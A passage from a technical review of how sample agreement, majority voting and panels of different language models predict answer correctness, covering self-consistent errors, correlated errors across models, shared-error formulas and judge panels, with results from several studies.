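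They measured how often self-consistent errors occur in nine models, from Llama with 1 billion parameters to Qwen2.5 with 72 billion, on the trivia test TriviaQA and the science test SciQ. Other errors fell sharply as model size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly. Larger models therefore make fewer mistakes, but resampling exposes a smaller share of them. This does not necessarily make a larger model's unanimous answers less reliable, because the number of correct unanimous answers can also grow.

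The team then tested error detectors on two sets of equal size, one of self-consistent errors and one of other errors. Semantic entropy, one of the detectors, draws ten samples, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, its AUROC was 0.88 on other errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. Across four models and two tests, it ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors and from 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

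Most of this fall follows from the definition. If every wrong answer has complete agreement, a right answer with complete agreement ties with them, and any other right answer scores lower. The AUROC then equals half the share of right answers with complete agreement, so it cannot exceed 0.5. A value of 0.46 would mean that about 92 percent of the right answers were unanimous. The calculation is approximate because the detector draws its own samples, which is why two of the eight results could come out slightly above 0.5. The experiment also shows that other signals lose accuracy. A small network trained to recognise errors from Llama-3.1-8B's internal values scored 0.79 on SciQ, down from 0.92. Adding evidence from a second model's internal values raised the score to 0.87.

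In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) measured how many errors fall into the high-agreement group for newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 800 questions from finance exams and financial reports. They compared the answer to each original question with the answers to three altered versions, for up to ten kinds of alteration, such as reordered options, paraphrases and translations. Their consistency score therefore mostly measures agreement across altered prompts rather than across repeated samples of one prompt.

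| Consistency score | Share of all answers | Wrong answers in this group | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 90% | 6% | 60% |
| Below 0.8 | 10% | 34% | 40% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the last column. Most errors were in the high-consistency group, which a filter would accept, and in 78 percent of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every version, so a stricter threshold removed few of them. A filter that accepts nine-tenths of all answers will also accept most of the errors unless it is very accurate. The third column matters more to someone deciding whether to accept one answer. Filtering cut the error rate from 8.7 percent for all answers to 5.8 percent for the high-consistency group. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, high-consistency answers were wrong about eight times as often.

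### Questions on which voting lowers accuracy

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compares the accuracy of one sample with that of a vote among 64 on each question. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered all 198 GPQA Diamond questions at least 64 times each. For both models, the vote was less accurate than one sample on more than half of the questions, although it raised average accuracy. The last row gives the number of questions whose most common answer was wrong, calculated from the accuracies that Bahuguna reports at different levels of agreement.

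| Result on 198 questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy of a vote among 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which the vote was worse | 112 (56.6%) | 130 (65.7%) |
| Questions whose most common answer was wrong | 125 | 136 |

The last two rows nearly match because a vote returns the most common answer. If that answer is wrong but the model is sometimes right, a large vote will almost never be right, though a single sample might be. The remaining questions are mainly those the model never answers correctly, so voting can't lower accuracy on them. In a second set of 64 samples per question, Qwen2.5-7B was never right on ten questions, which is close to the difference of 13 in the table. Bahuguna also attributes the losses to the model's distribution of answers on each question.

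Voting can raise average accuracy even when it lowers accuracy on most questions, because the gains on the other questions can be larger. Suppose a model is right in 20 percent of samples on six questions, where a wrong answer is the most common, and in 55 percent on four others. One sample is right 34 percent of the time on average. A vote over very many samples is right on the four questions and wrong on the six, so its accuracy is 40 percent. Voting lowers accuracy by 20 points on each of the six questions and raises it by 45 points on each of the four.

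This makes "voting hurts most questions" a poor argument against voting for a user who cares about average accuracy. Still, recognising the questions on which the vote will fail could improve accuracy. Bahuguna estimated that an oracle that chose the best number of samples for each question would score 48.6 percent with Qwen2.5-7B and 44.0 percent with Llama-3-8B. These figures are probably four or five points too high, because Bahuguna used the same samples to choose the number and to score it.

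Bahuguna tried to approach the oracle with an agreement gate, which draws eight samples and accepts their most common answer if at least 75 percent of them give it. Otherwise, it takes a vote among 64 samples. The gate scored 36.8 and 31.2 percent with the two models, in each case a tenth of a point below the plain vote, and used 29 to 37 percent fewer samples. None of the 22 settings Bahuguna tried did meaningfully better than the plain vote.

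Bahuguna first explained the failure by saying that confidence does not track correctness, then withdrew this as a general explanation and left the question open. The failure is partly due to the gate's design. If six of eight samples agree, a vote among 64 will usually return the same answer, so the gate can reduce the number of samples but seldom changes the result. To gain accuracy, it would have to accept a single sample exactly where the most common answer is wrong, and the agreement rate did little to identify those questions. Qwen2.5-7B's most common answer was right on 52.5 percent of the questions with at least 75 percent agreement, 27.7 percent of those between 50 and 75 percent, and 33.9 percent of those below 50. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 28.6, 33.3 and 30.4 percent, so its high-agreement answers were no better than the others. Llama-3-8B's accuracy was barely above the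 25 percent expected from guessing, so there was little for any score to detect.

Token probabilities did not help to choose among the samples on a question either. Bahuguna measured the ratio between the probability Qwen2.5-7B gave the option letter it wrote and the probability it gave the next-best letter. Even in samples that disagreed with the most common answer, the typical ratio was several hundred million to one. When Bahuguna pooled all questions, 82 percent of right samples and 76 percent of wrong ones had a ratio above about 22,000. But among samples for the same question, the ratio did not differ detectably between right and wrong ones. A signal can therefore give some information about which questions a model gets right without helping to choose among its conflicting answers to one question.

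### The same model with reasoning on and off

Models that reason at length are more accurate, but their remaining errors may be harder to catch by voting. Althoubi tested this with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, in which reasoning can be turned on or off without changing the training data or model size. Each model answered every question eight times on five tests: MATH-500, the American mathematics competitions AIME and AMC, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

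Althoubi's collision index measures how often wrong answers coincide. For one question with n wrong samples, of which n_a give the wrong answer a, it is

C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Suppose two of eight samples are right and the other six give 40, 40, 40, 40, 35 and 15. The formula gives (4 × 3) / (6 × 5) = 0.4, since six of the 15 pairs of wrong answers match. The index is 1 if all wrong answers are the same and 0 if they all differ. It is the pairwise agreement rate from an earlier section, calculated for wrong answers only. Althoubi averages it over the questions with at least two wrong samples.

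The index was higher with reasoning on in all ten combinations of test and model size. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. The last two columns show the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right. Althoubi calls these questions the danger zone, because only on them can wrong answers that agree outvote the correct one.

| Test | Collision index, reasoning off | Collision index, reasoning on | Danger zone, reasoning off | Danger zone, reasoning on |
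|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 21.4% | 15.0% |

A model that makes fewer errors makes them on harder questions, so the two modes contribute different questions to the average. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions where both modes produced at least two errors. One of the ten comparisons had too few such questions. In the other nine, the index was again higher with reasoning on, by a median of 0.12, compared with 0.13 for all questions. Some of the individual differences are within the noise, so the evidence is their consistent direction rather than any single result, and it comes from only two models.

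Voting still did not become less useful overall, because reasoning also shrank the danger zone. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the zone covered 36.9 percent of questions with reasoning off and 13.6 percent with it on. Wrong answers matched more often, but far fewer questions had enough of them for this to matter. Within the danger zone, when at least one sample was right, the vote was right in 9.8 percent of cases for Althoubi's four reasoning models and 14.4 percent for the four others. Concentrated errors should produce a difference in this direction, but there were too few such questions to rule out chance.

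A simple comparison of accuracy gains hides this. On MATH-500, going from one sample to a vote among eight added 3.5 points on average for models without long reasoning and only 1.1 points for models with it. But a model that is already right 95 percent of the time cannot gain more than five points. Althoubi corrects for this by dividing the gain by the headroom, the accuracy still missing:

fraction of headroom = (accuracy with eight − accuracy with one) / (1 − accuracy with one)

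Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 84.4 to 89.4 percent, recovering 32 percent of the 15.6 points that separated it from a perfect score. With reasoning, its accuracy rose from 94.8 to 96.4 percent, recovering 31 percent of the missing 5.2 points. Averaged over four models of each kind, the recovered share was 25 percent both with and without reasoning. On the other four tests, the models with reasoning recovered 16 percent of the missing accuracy, compared with 9 percent for the models without it.

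The agreement rate predicted correctness slightly better with reasoning off. On MATH-500, its AUROC was 0.95 without reasoning and 0.92 with it for Qwen3-8B, and 0.96 and 0.94 for Qwen3-32B. On the other four tests combined, it was 0.87 without reasoning and 0.81 with it for Qwen3-8B, and 0.89 and 0.83 for Qwen3-32B. This fits the collision results, since wrong answers that match each other raise the agreement rate and are harder to tell from right ones.

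### Why the results seem to conflict

Correlations as low as 0.20 and AUROC values above 0.9 suggest opposite conclusions about the same signal. Some of the difference comes from the statistics. If p is the share of votes that are right and few questions have the same agreement rate, the two measures are related by

rank correlation ≈ √(3p(1 − p)) × (2 × AUROC − 1)

The square root reaches its maximum of 0.87 when half the votes are right and shrinks when nearly all of them are right or wrong. If 95 percent of votes are right, an AUROC of 0.90 gives a rank correlation of only 0.30. The table uses the formula to convert Ding's correlations to AUROCs. Many runs had complete or nearly complete agreement, so the converted values are rough and probably a little too high.

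| Source | GPQA Diamond | Open mathematics questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ding, converted to AUROC | 0.62 to 0.72 | 0.74 to 0.87 (AIME) |
| Althoubi | 0.61 to 0.80 | 0.92 to 0.96 (MATH-500, Qwen3 models) |

On the test that both used with the same format, the ranges overlap. Agreement ranked answers better on mathematics in both cases.

The answer format accounts for some of that gap, because a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question looks like any other right answer. Althoubi derives a ceiling for the AUROC from a simple model of guessing. Suppose that a model solves a fraction K of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. With accuracy a and a chance c of guessing correctly, K = (a − c) / (1 − c). Even a score that places every solved question above every wrong answer can't separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so

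AUROC ≤ K/a + ½ × (1 − K)c/a

With four options and an accuracy of 50 percent, K is one third. Two-thirds of the right answers come from solved questions and one third from luck, so the ceiling is 0.67 + 0.17 = 0.83. Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model, had an accuracy of 38.6 percent on GPQA. By the same calculation, more than half of its right answers would be lucky and its ceiling is 0.74, but its agreement reached only 0.61. All 16 results on multiple-choice tests were at least 0.09 below their ceilings, so luck is not the only cause of error in the filter. Shared wrong answers probably explain part of the remaining gap. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) compared eight combinations of model, prompt and test, and agreement on wrong answers was highest in the four that used GPQA. However, it covered only three sizes of one model, which is too few to separate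 the effect of format from other differences.

The AUROC also depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. MATH-500 contains many problems that a model always gets right and a few on which its answers vary, so a high AUROC requires only separating easy problems from hard ones. When a test contains mostly hard questions, a high AUROC requires separating right answers from wrong ones among questions of similar difficulty, which is harder. Pooling tests adds back comparisons between easy and hard questions. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, the AUROC was 0.74 on GPQA and 0.72 on MMLU-Pro, but 0.81 on the four tests other than MATH-500 pooled.

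Sorting questions by difficulty can also mislead in the other direction. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that on the 36 hardest of 200 questions, AI agents that acted consistently across runs were marked wrong in 52 of 61 cases. About 30 percent of those 52 answers were correct but worded in a way the grader rejected, which leaves about 36 errors. The paper counted a question as hard if the models averaged less than 40 percent correct on it, so a high error rate on these questions was guaranteed.

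### When a user can rely on high agreement

The next table compares answers that pass an agreement threshold with all answers. The first row comes from Sethi's tests with four samples per question. The second comes from *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which sampled GPT-5 five times on each of 1,037 multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test. The third row is from Zhang and colleagues, the next two are from Ding, and the last two are from Bahuguna.

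| Test and model | Rule for accepting | Accuracy of all answers | Coverage | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, four samples | Highest agreement | 83.5% | 60% | 97.3% |
| Law school test, GPT-5 | All five samples agree | 99.0% | 93% | About 99% or more |
| Finance, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Consistency of 0.8 or more | 91% | 90% | 94% |
| GPQA, GPT-4.1 mini with steps | At least 80% agreement | 58% | 59% | 72% |
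| GPQA, GPT-4.1 | At least 80% agreement | 48% | 77% | 52% |
| GPQA, Qwen2.5-7B | At least 75% agreement | 37% | 30% | 53% |
| GPQA, Llama-3-8B | At least 75% agreement | 31% | 18% | 29% |

High agreement was reliable where the model was already right on most questions of the same kind. The law school result shows that this can be true of multiple-choice questions too. GPT-5's vote was wrong on only about ten questions, so at most ten of its roughly 960 unanimous answers were wrong. Voting also corrected 18 of its 28 wrong first answers and made no correct answer wrong. The paper calls this improvement negligible because it is under two percentage points.

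How often agreed answers are right depends on both the model's accuracy on the whole test and how informative agreement is, which varied between settings. In the finance experiment, the odds of an error were about eight times as high below the agreement threshold as above it. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, they were only about twice as high. Open-ended mathematics questions are the clearest case of agreement helping a model that often fails. *NoisyCoconut* (2026) adds random noise to a model's internal values to obtain different traces. No model in the paper exceeded 75 percent accuracy on GSM8K, but when five traces agreed, every model was right more than 90 percent of the time, with coverage between 31 and 53 percent.

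Other tasks offer no usable threshold. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) tested models that translate questions into database queries. Agreement between the text of the queries predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.68, and no threshold gave a group of answers with an error rate of 40 percent or less. Part of the problem may be that comparing text treats two correct queries as different if they are worded differently.

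A user therefore has to measure the accuracy of high-agreement answers on questions from the intended task that have known answers. If 60 accepted answers contain no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 5 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out an error rate above 1 percent takes about 300 accepted answers without a mistake. A test with few errors also gives an imprecise estimate of how well agreement ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Sethi compared confidence scores on 60 GSM8K answers from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but only four were wrong, so the AUROC of 0.75 for agreement among samples could reflect anything from no information to perfect ranking.

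The measurement should use the same model and settings as the final system. Althoubi fitted a score that combined agreement with five other signals on one family of models and applied it to another. The ranking of answers mostly held, but in the worst case the calibration error was 3.5 times as large as that of a score fitted on the second family. A threshold chosen for one model could therefore accept far more errors from another. On multiple-choice tests, shuffling the options between samples would also keep a preference for one position from being counted as agreement on the content.

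## Agreement between different models

If a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, more samples from that model will not help. Another model may have a different most common answer, so having several models solve the problem could correct errors that one model repeats.

The benefit of comparing different models depends on how much their errors differ. Suppose three models are each wrong on 20 percent of questions. If no two of them fail on the same question, at least two are right on every question, so a majority vote is always right. If all three give the same wrong answers to the same questions, the vote is wrong on 20 percent of questions, the same as a single model.

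### Other models as selectors

Liu tested whether a panel of other models, called an LLM-jury, can choose among one model's solutions better than a vote among those solutions can. As in Liu's self-grading test, Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem. The panel consisted of DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, from three other companies. Each solved the problem once without seeing the candidates. The program returned the candidate whose answer matched the most panel members' answers and broke ties by how often an answer appeared among the 12. The table shows accuracy in percent.

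| Test | Questions | Self-consistency | Qwen scores its own candidates | Panel | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2 | 93.2 | 96.6 | 98.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 65.4 | 62.2 | 72.6 | 79.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 33.3 | 26.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 43.8 | 43.9 | 46.2 | 48.9 |
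| GSM8K | 1,319 | 96.7 | 95.9 | 97.2 | 97.9 |

OlympiadBench gives the most reliable result because it has many questions and room for improvement. There, the panel recovered 7.2 of the 13.7 points between self-consistency and the oracle. The gain on AIME 2024 is larger but amounts to only six problems, and the gain on GPQA could be chance.

### Whether the panel is simply stronger

The panel may win because its members are better than Qwen3-235B at these problems, whether or not their errors differ in any useful way. Liu's figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 support this explanation on competition mathematics. A vote among 12 solutions from DeepSeek alone did about as well as the panel on OlympiadBench (72.1 percent against 72.6) and much better on AIME 2024 (63.3 against 56.7) and AIME 2025 (53.3 against 40.0). On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, however, DeepSeek's vote was less accurate than the panel.

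A panel of models also improved the accuracy of choosing among DeepSeek's solutions, from 72.1 to 76.9 percent on OlympiadBench and from 63.3 to 83.3 percent on AIME 2024. But that panel included Claude and Kimi, which seem to have been its strongest members on AIME 2024. When Claude, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek all answered directly, their vote scored 70 percent. The score fell to 50 percent without Claude or Kimi and rose to 77 percent without Qwen or DeepSeek.

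In a test that holds panel size and average accuracy fixed, Liu compares several samples of one model, averaged over the four models, with panels of different models. On AIME 2024, the panels of different models were 12.5 to 16.7 points more accurate, or about four to five problems. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the difference ranged from −0.8 to +3.6 points. Liu reports no matched comparison for OlympiadBench.

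The matched test therefore supports the idea that different errors help, but only on one set of 30 problems. It also matches only the average member, so the strongest member, sampled four times, could still beat the panel. Liu acknowledges that a panel's vote does not beat its best member when the members differ greatly in strength.

### The chance that every model gives the same wrong answer

Agreement between models cannot reveal an error when they all give the same wrong answer. Liu calls the frequency of this outcome the shared-error floor and derives it from the models' average accuracy a, the correlation ρ between their errors, and the shared-misconception rate s, which is the chance that a model that answers incorrectly gives the question's most tempting wrong answer.

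The derivation treats some questions as harder than others. On each question, every model has the same probability p of being right, and p varies between questions according to a Beta distribution with parameters ak and (1 − a)k, where k = 1/ρ − 1. This distribution has an average of a, and its spread gives the errors of any two models a correlation of exactly ρ. Once p is fixed, the models err independently. All M models are then wrong with probability (1 − p)^M, and they all choose the tempting answer with probability s^M. Averaging over p gives

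floor = s^M × Π_j ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j)

where j runs from 0 to M − 1. Each factor in the product is the chance that one more model is wrong, given that all the previous ones were.

For four models with a = 0.7, ρ = 0.3 and s = 0.5, k is 2.33. The first model is wrong on 30 percent of questions. When it is wrong, the second is also wrong 51 percent of the time. The third is wrong 62 percent of the time when the first two are, and the fourth is wrong 69 percent of the time when the first three are, so all four are wrong on 6.6 percent of questions. Multiplying by 0.5⁴ gives a floor of about 0.4 percent, compared with about 0.05 percent (0.3⁴ × 0.5⁴) if errors were independent. The floor is even more sensitive to s, and would be 4.3 percent if s were 0.9.

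The next table compares the formula with the four models' answers. All figures are percentages, and the last three columns cover questions on which the whole panel gave the same wrong answer.

| Test | Questions with a unanimous answer | Right when unanimous | Observed floor | Formula with a single s | Revised formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.5 | 98.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| MATH-500 | 85.0 | 99.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
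| OlympiadBench | 53.4 | 92.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 33.3 | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 13.1 | 76.9 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.0 | 70.2 | 14.3 | 41.1 | 15.5 |

The formula with a single s predicted a floor of 41.1 percent on MMLU-Pro, nearly three times the observed floor. Liu attributes the overestimate to the benchmark's ten answer options and replaces s^M with a sum over several tempting answers. This change reduced the average error in the predicted floor from 4.6 to 0.9 points. But on MMLU-Pro the three leading wrong answers account for 75, 21 and 4 percent of the errors, and 0.21⁴ is 0.002, so the extra terms add almost nothing. Most of the correction must come from a lower estimate of the leading answer's share.

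A related formula predicts how often the panel's vote is right. It was off by 2.8 points on average and by about ten on AIME 2025. Liu calls the approach parameter-free because no value is tuned to match the result. It still needs an answer key, since a, ρ and s all depend on which answers were wrong. Liu estimates that a few hundred questions with known answers are enough.

The high floor on MMLU-Pro may be partly an artefact. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 85 percent on a sample of MMLU-Pro, but Liu's four-model vote, which includes it, scored 45.8 percent. If Claude is wrong on only about 15 percent of the questions, the floor could reach 14.3 percent only if the other three models shared nearly all of its errors. A problem with how the questions were posed or graded is more likely.

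Liu read the six GPQA questions on which the panel was unanimously wrong. In two, the panel's answer was correct but worded differently from the official one. In the other four, the models shared a convention or an assumption. In one of these, for example, the models all linked an absorption line to its usual source in astronomy, the 21-centimetre line of hydrogen, while the official answer was cold interstellar gas. In another, the panel's answer differed from the official one only in its units, so it is arguably not an error of reasoning.

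When different models all gave the same answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was more likely to be correct. But agreement across the panel separated correct answers from incorrect ones less well than a single model's agreement with itself. On AIME 2024, the panel's AUROC was 0.10 to 0.13 lower at the same number of answers. Agreement also saved computation. Liu asked two models first and used the other two only when the first two disagreed. This matched the full panel's accuracy with 2.2 model calls per problem on MATH-500 and 3.4 on GPQA.

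### How alike the errors are

Liu measured an average error correlation of 0.68 between samples of one model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 between models from different companies. The correlation between models from different companies was therefore only about a third lower than between samples of one model.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with answers from 71 models, pairs matched 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choice among three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, pairs matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice. Two of the models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer,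 matched on 99.9 percent of their joint errors, although neither company has announced a link between the models.

When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, by 2 points on Helm and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. More accurate models also matched more often in these cases, even across companies. But accurate models are less often wrong together, so panels of them do not necessarily make more shared errors overall. Their remaining errors fall on harder questions, some of which have very tempting options or a wrong official answer.

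A shared error requires both models to be wrong, so it depends on accuracy as well as correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between these errors, both accept the same false claim at the rate

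p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each err on 20 percent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both err on 8.8 percent of those claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 reduces this to 7.2 percent. Lowering both error rates to 15 percent while keeping the correlation at 0.3 reduces it to 6.1 percent.

Gorbett and colleagues found this pattern when they trained small classifiers on the internal values of 15 open models to predict whether a claim is true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent of false claims. With another type, the correlation also fell, but shared errors rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. A second model's accuracy should therefore usually matter more than its developer.

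### Questions that every model gets wrong

A vote, or any other method that returns one of the models' answers, fails on every question that all the models get wrong. Chen calls the share of such questions β, and the accuracy of these methods can't exceed 1 − β. Liu's floor can't exceed β, because it counts only the questions on which the models' wrong answers also match.

The correlation between pairs of models does not determine β. The table shows two invented panels of three models, A, B and C, answering four questions with two options each.

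| Question | Models wrong in panel X | Models wrong in panel Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | B and C | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | A and B | C |

In both panels, each model is wrong on half the questions and any two are wrong together on a quarter of them, as they would be if their errors were independent, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Yet β is 0 in panel X and 25 percent in panel Y, and a majority vote is right on one question in panel X and three in panel Y. Low pairwise correlation therefore guarantees neither a low β nor an accurate vote.

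Chen measured β on up to 67 models from 21 providers.

| Test | Models | Questions | Best model | Oracle | Every model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 17 questions (5.2%) |
| Programming contests | 18 | 63 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 5 questions (7.9%) |
| GPQA, four options | 52 | 130 | 84.6% | 100% | None |

A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted a β of only 2.1 percent on MATH-500, well below the observed 5.2 percent. The prediction was accurate for two models but became less accurate as more were added. Chen concludes that all the models fail together on some questions, which correlations between pairs cannot capture.

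The GPQA result depends on the answer format. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions, average accuracy fell from 66 to 51 percent, and every model failed on 10 questions that at least one had previously answered correctly. The earlier successes on those 10 may have been lucky guesses among the four options.

The MATH-500 figure probably overstates how often all models fail. Liu's pool of 12 solutions per problem by Qwen3-235B included at least one correct solution for all but seven of the 500 problems (98.6 percent). At least ten of the 17 problems that Chen counts as failures for all 67 models therefore had a solution that Liu's grader accepted. Chen's program looked for exact matches and may have rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form. The best model's score of 83.6 percent also suggests this, since the much smaller Qwen3-8B reached 94.8 percent in Althoubi's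 tests.

### When a panel does worse than its best member

In a panel of three, the two weaker models can outvote the best one. Their votes help when both are right and the best model is wrong, and hurt when both give the same wrong answer and the best model is right. Suppose that the errors are independent and that each question has two options. The vote beats the best model only if

w₁/(1 − w₁) × w₂/(1 − w₂) > b/(1 − b)

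where b is the accuracy of the best model and w₁ and w₂ are those of the others. A model with 90 percent accuracy has odds of 9 to 1 of being right, so two equally accurate partners need odds of at least 3 to 1 each, or 75 percent. With partners at 70 percent, the vote is right 86.8 percent of the time, and with partners at 80 percent it is right 92.8 percent of the time. Shared errors usually raise the bar, because the partners are then less often right where the best model fails.

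Chen tested all 455 possible panels of three from 15 models. On average, a panel's vote was 10 points less accurate than its best member on MMLU-Pro and 2 points less accurate on an easier mix of tests. Chen then chose six models with similar accuracies, between 74 and 86.5 percent, and compared panels of three with three samples of the best model. The mixed panels scored 2.7 points higher on average, and higher in all 60 ways of dividing the samples. On MATH-500 the gain was 2.0 points, which could be chance.

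Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. The models' accuracies varied widely, from 57.7 to 90.5 percent. A majority vote scored 84.3 percent, about ten points above the average model, but the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 19 more questions right.

Manrique and colleagues blame shared errors, since the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. That average may include questions that only one model missed, where a match is automatic. They also conclude that the models collectively know the answers, because at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. But 15 blind guesses among four options would include the right one 98.7 percent of the time, so this figure is not evidence of knowledge. The four strongest models each beat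 the vote, which suggests that the eleven weaker ones were at least part of the problem.

A panel of different models can still beat its best member. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models 169 multiple-choice radiology questions. The majority answer was right on 153 questions, compared with 148 for the best model, even though one model was right on only 63. The researchers then gave every model the same report of evidence retrieved from a radiology reference work.

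| Condition | Average model | Best model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 74% | 148 right | 153 right |
| Question and shared evidence | 81% | 154 right | 149 right |

The evidence helped most of the models, but their vote became slightly worse. The median share of models giving the most common answer rose from 85 to 97 percent, and on 11 questions more models agreed on a wrong answer. Models that read the same report can all be misled by it. But the differences of four to six questions are small, and some of the study's agreement figures look wrong. It reports a median share of 15 percent for the leading answer on one group of questions, which would require at least seven different answers.

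More members do not remove shared errors either. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, proved that for yes-or-no questions with independent errors, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, a less accurate model that fails on different questions can be the better addition. They also calculated the error that remains in an unlimited panel of equally accurate models:

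Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

Here α is each model's accuracy, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores that determine whether each model errs. With α = 0.7 and ρ = 0.3, the panel is still wrong 17 percent of the time. The formula uses the kind of statistical model that underestimated joint failures in Chen's data, so the limiting error rate may be higher in practice.

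A user who has a few hundred questions with known answers can find out which model is best and whether a vote beats it. Without such questions, a vote avoids the risk of choosing a weak model. Weighting votes by measured accuracy changed Liu's results by at most 1.1 points.

### Panels that judge

A panel of judges evaluates an existing text and does not need to solve the problem first, but in practice judging and solving can overlap. The main task in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* was to label how two short statements relate, so each judge was answering a question itself. The nine models counted as only two independent votes. The table shows accuracy in percent on 1,000 items from each of three tests, where the reference answer is the majority label of 100 people.

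| Test | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| SNLI | 77.7 | 84.2 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7 | 91.2 |

On MNLI, the judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9 percent of them. Nine equally accurate, independent judges would almost never all give the same wrong answer. People also disagreed about many of these items, so some of the errors are defensible readings. But the panel had just as few effective votes on a separate test where judges chose the better of two responses.

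In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), Wang, Singh and colleagues at Amazon used panels of models to find wrong steps in long solutions. Each model reads a trace with numbered steps and lists the defects it finds. The models then debate their lists under a moderator model that sees the discussion but not the problem or the trace. The team tested this on 200 solutions to advanced competition problems, with the wrong steps marked by people. The score below is the harmonic mean of the percentage of wrong steps caught and the percentage of correct steps left alone.

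| Panel | Best member alone | Panel after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Five models, including GPT-5.4 | 83.9 | 84.4 |
| The same panel without GPT-5.4 | 73.7 | 81.7 |
| Five large open models | 69.4 | 80.2 |
| Five smaller open models | 65.4 | 80.8 |
| Three samples of gpt-oss-120b | 69.3 | 82.3 |
| Three samples of Qwen3.6-27B | 60.7 | 72.5 |

Three samples of one model gained as much as panels of five different models, so this gain did not require differently trained models. The panels also gained little from agreement. A majority vote on each step scored 9 to 26 points below the debate because it caught only 38 to 63 percent of the wrong steps. Combining all the lists did about as well as the debate, beating it in two of six panels. A single judge mostly fails by overlooking defects, which another reading can find, even by the same model. But when a model solves a problem wrongly, its samples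 may all repeat the same mistake.

### Estimating shared error without an answer key

Researchers have long estimated the accuracy of human raters from their agreement alone. The Dawid–Skene method, from 1979, treats the correct answers as unknown and estimates the error rates that best explain the votes. It assumes that the raters' errors are independent given the correct answer.

If three equally accurate models answer yes-or-no questions with independent errors, any two agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², where a is each model's accuracy. Agreement of 82 percent then implies an accuracy of 90 percent. But models with only 70 percent accuracy also agree on 82 percent of questions if their errors have a correlation of 0.57. Because the method assumes independent errors, it would estimate their accuracy at 90 percent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, neither this method nor weighting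 the judges by accuracy closed more than 11 percent of the gap between the panel and independent voters, even with access to the correct answers.

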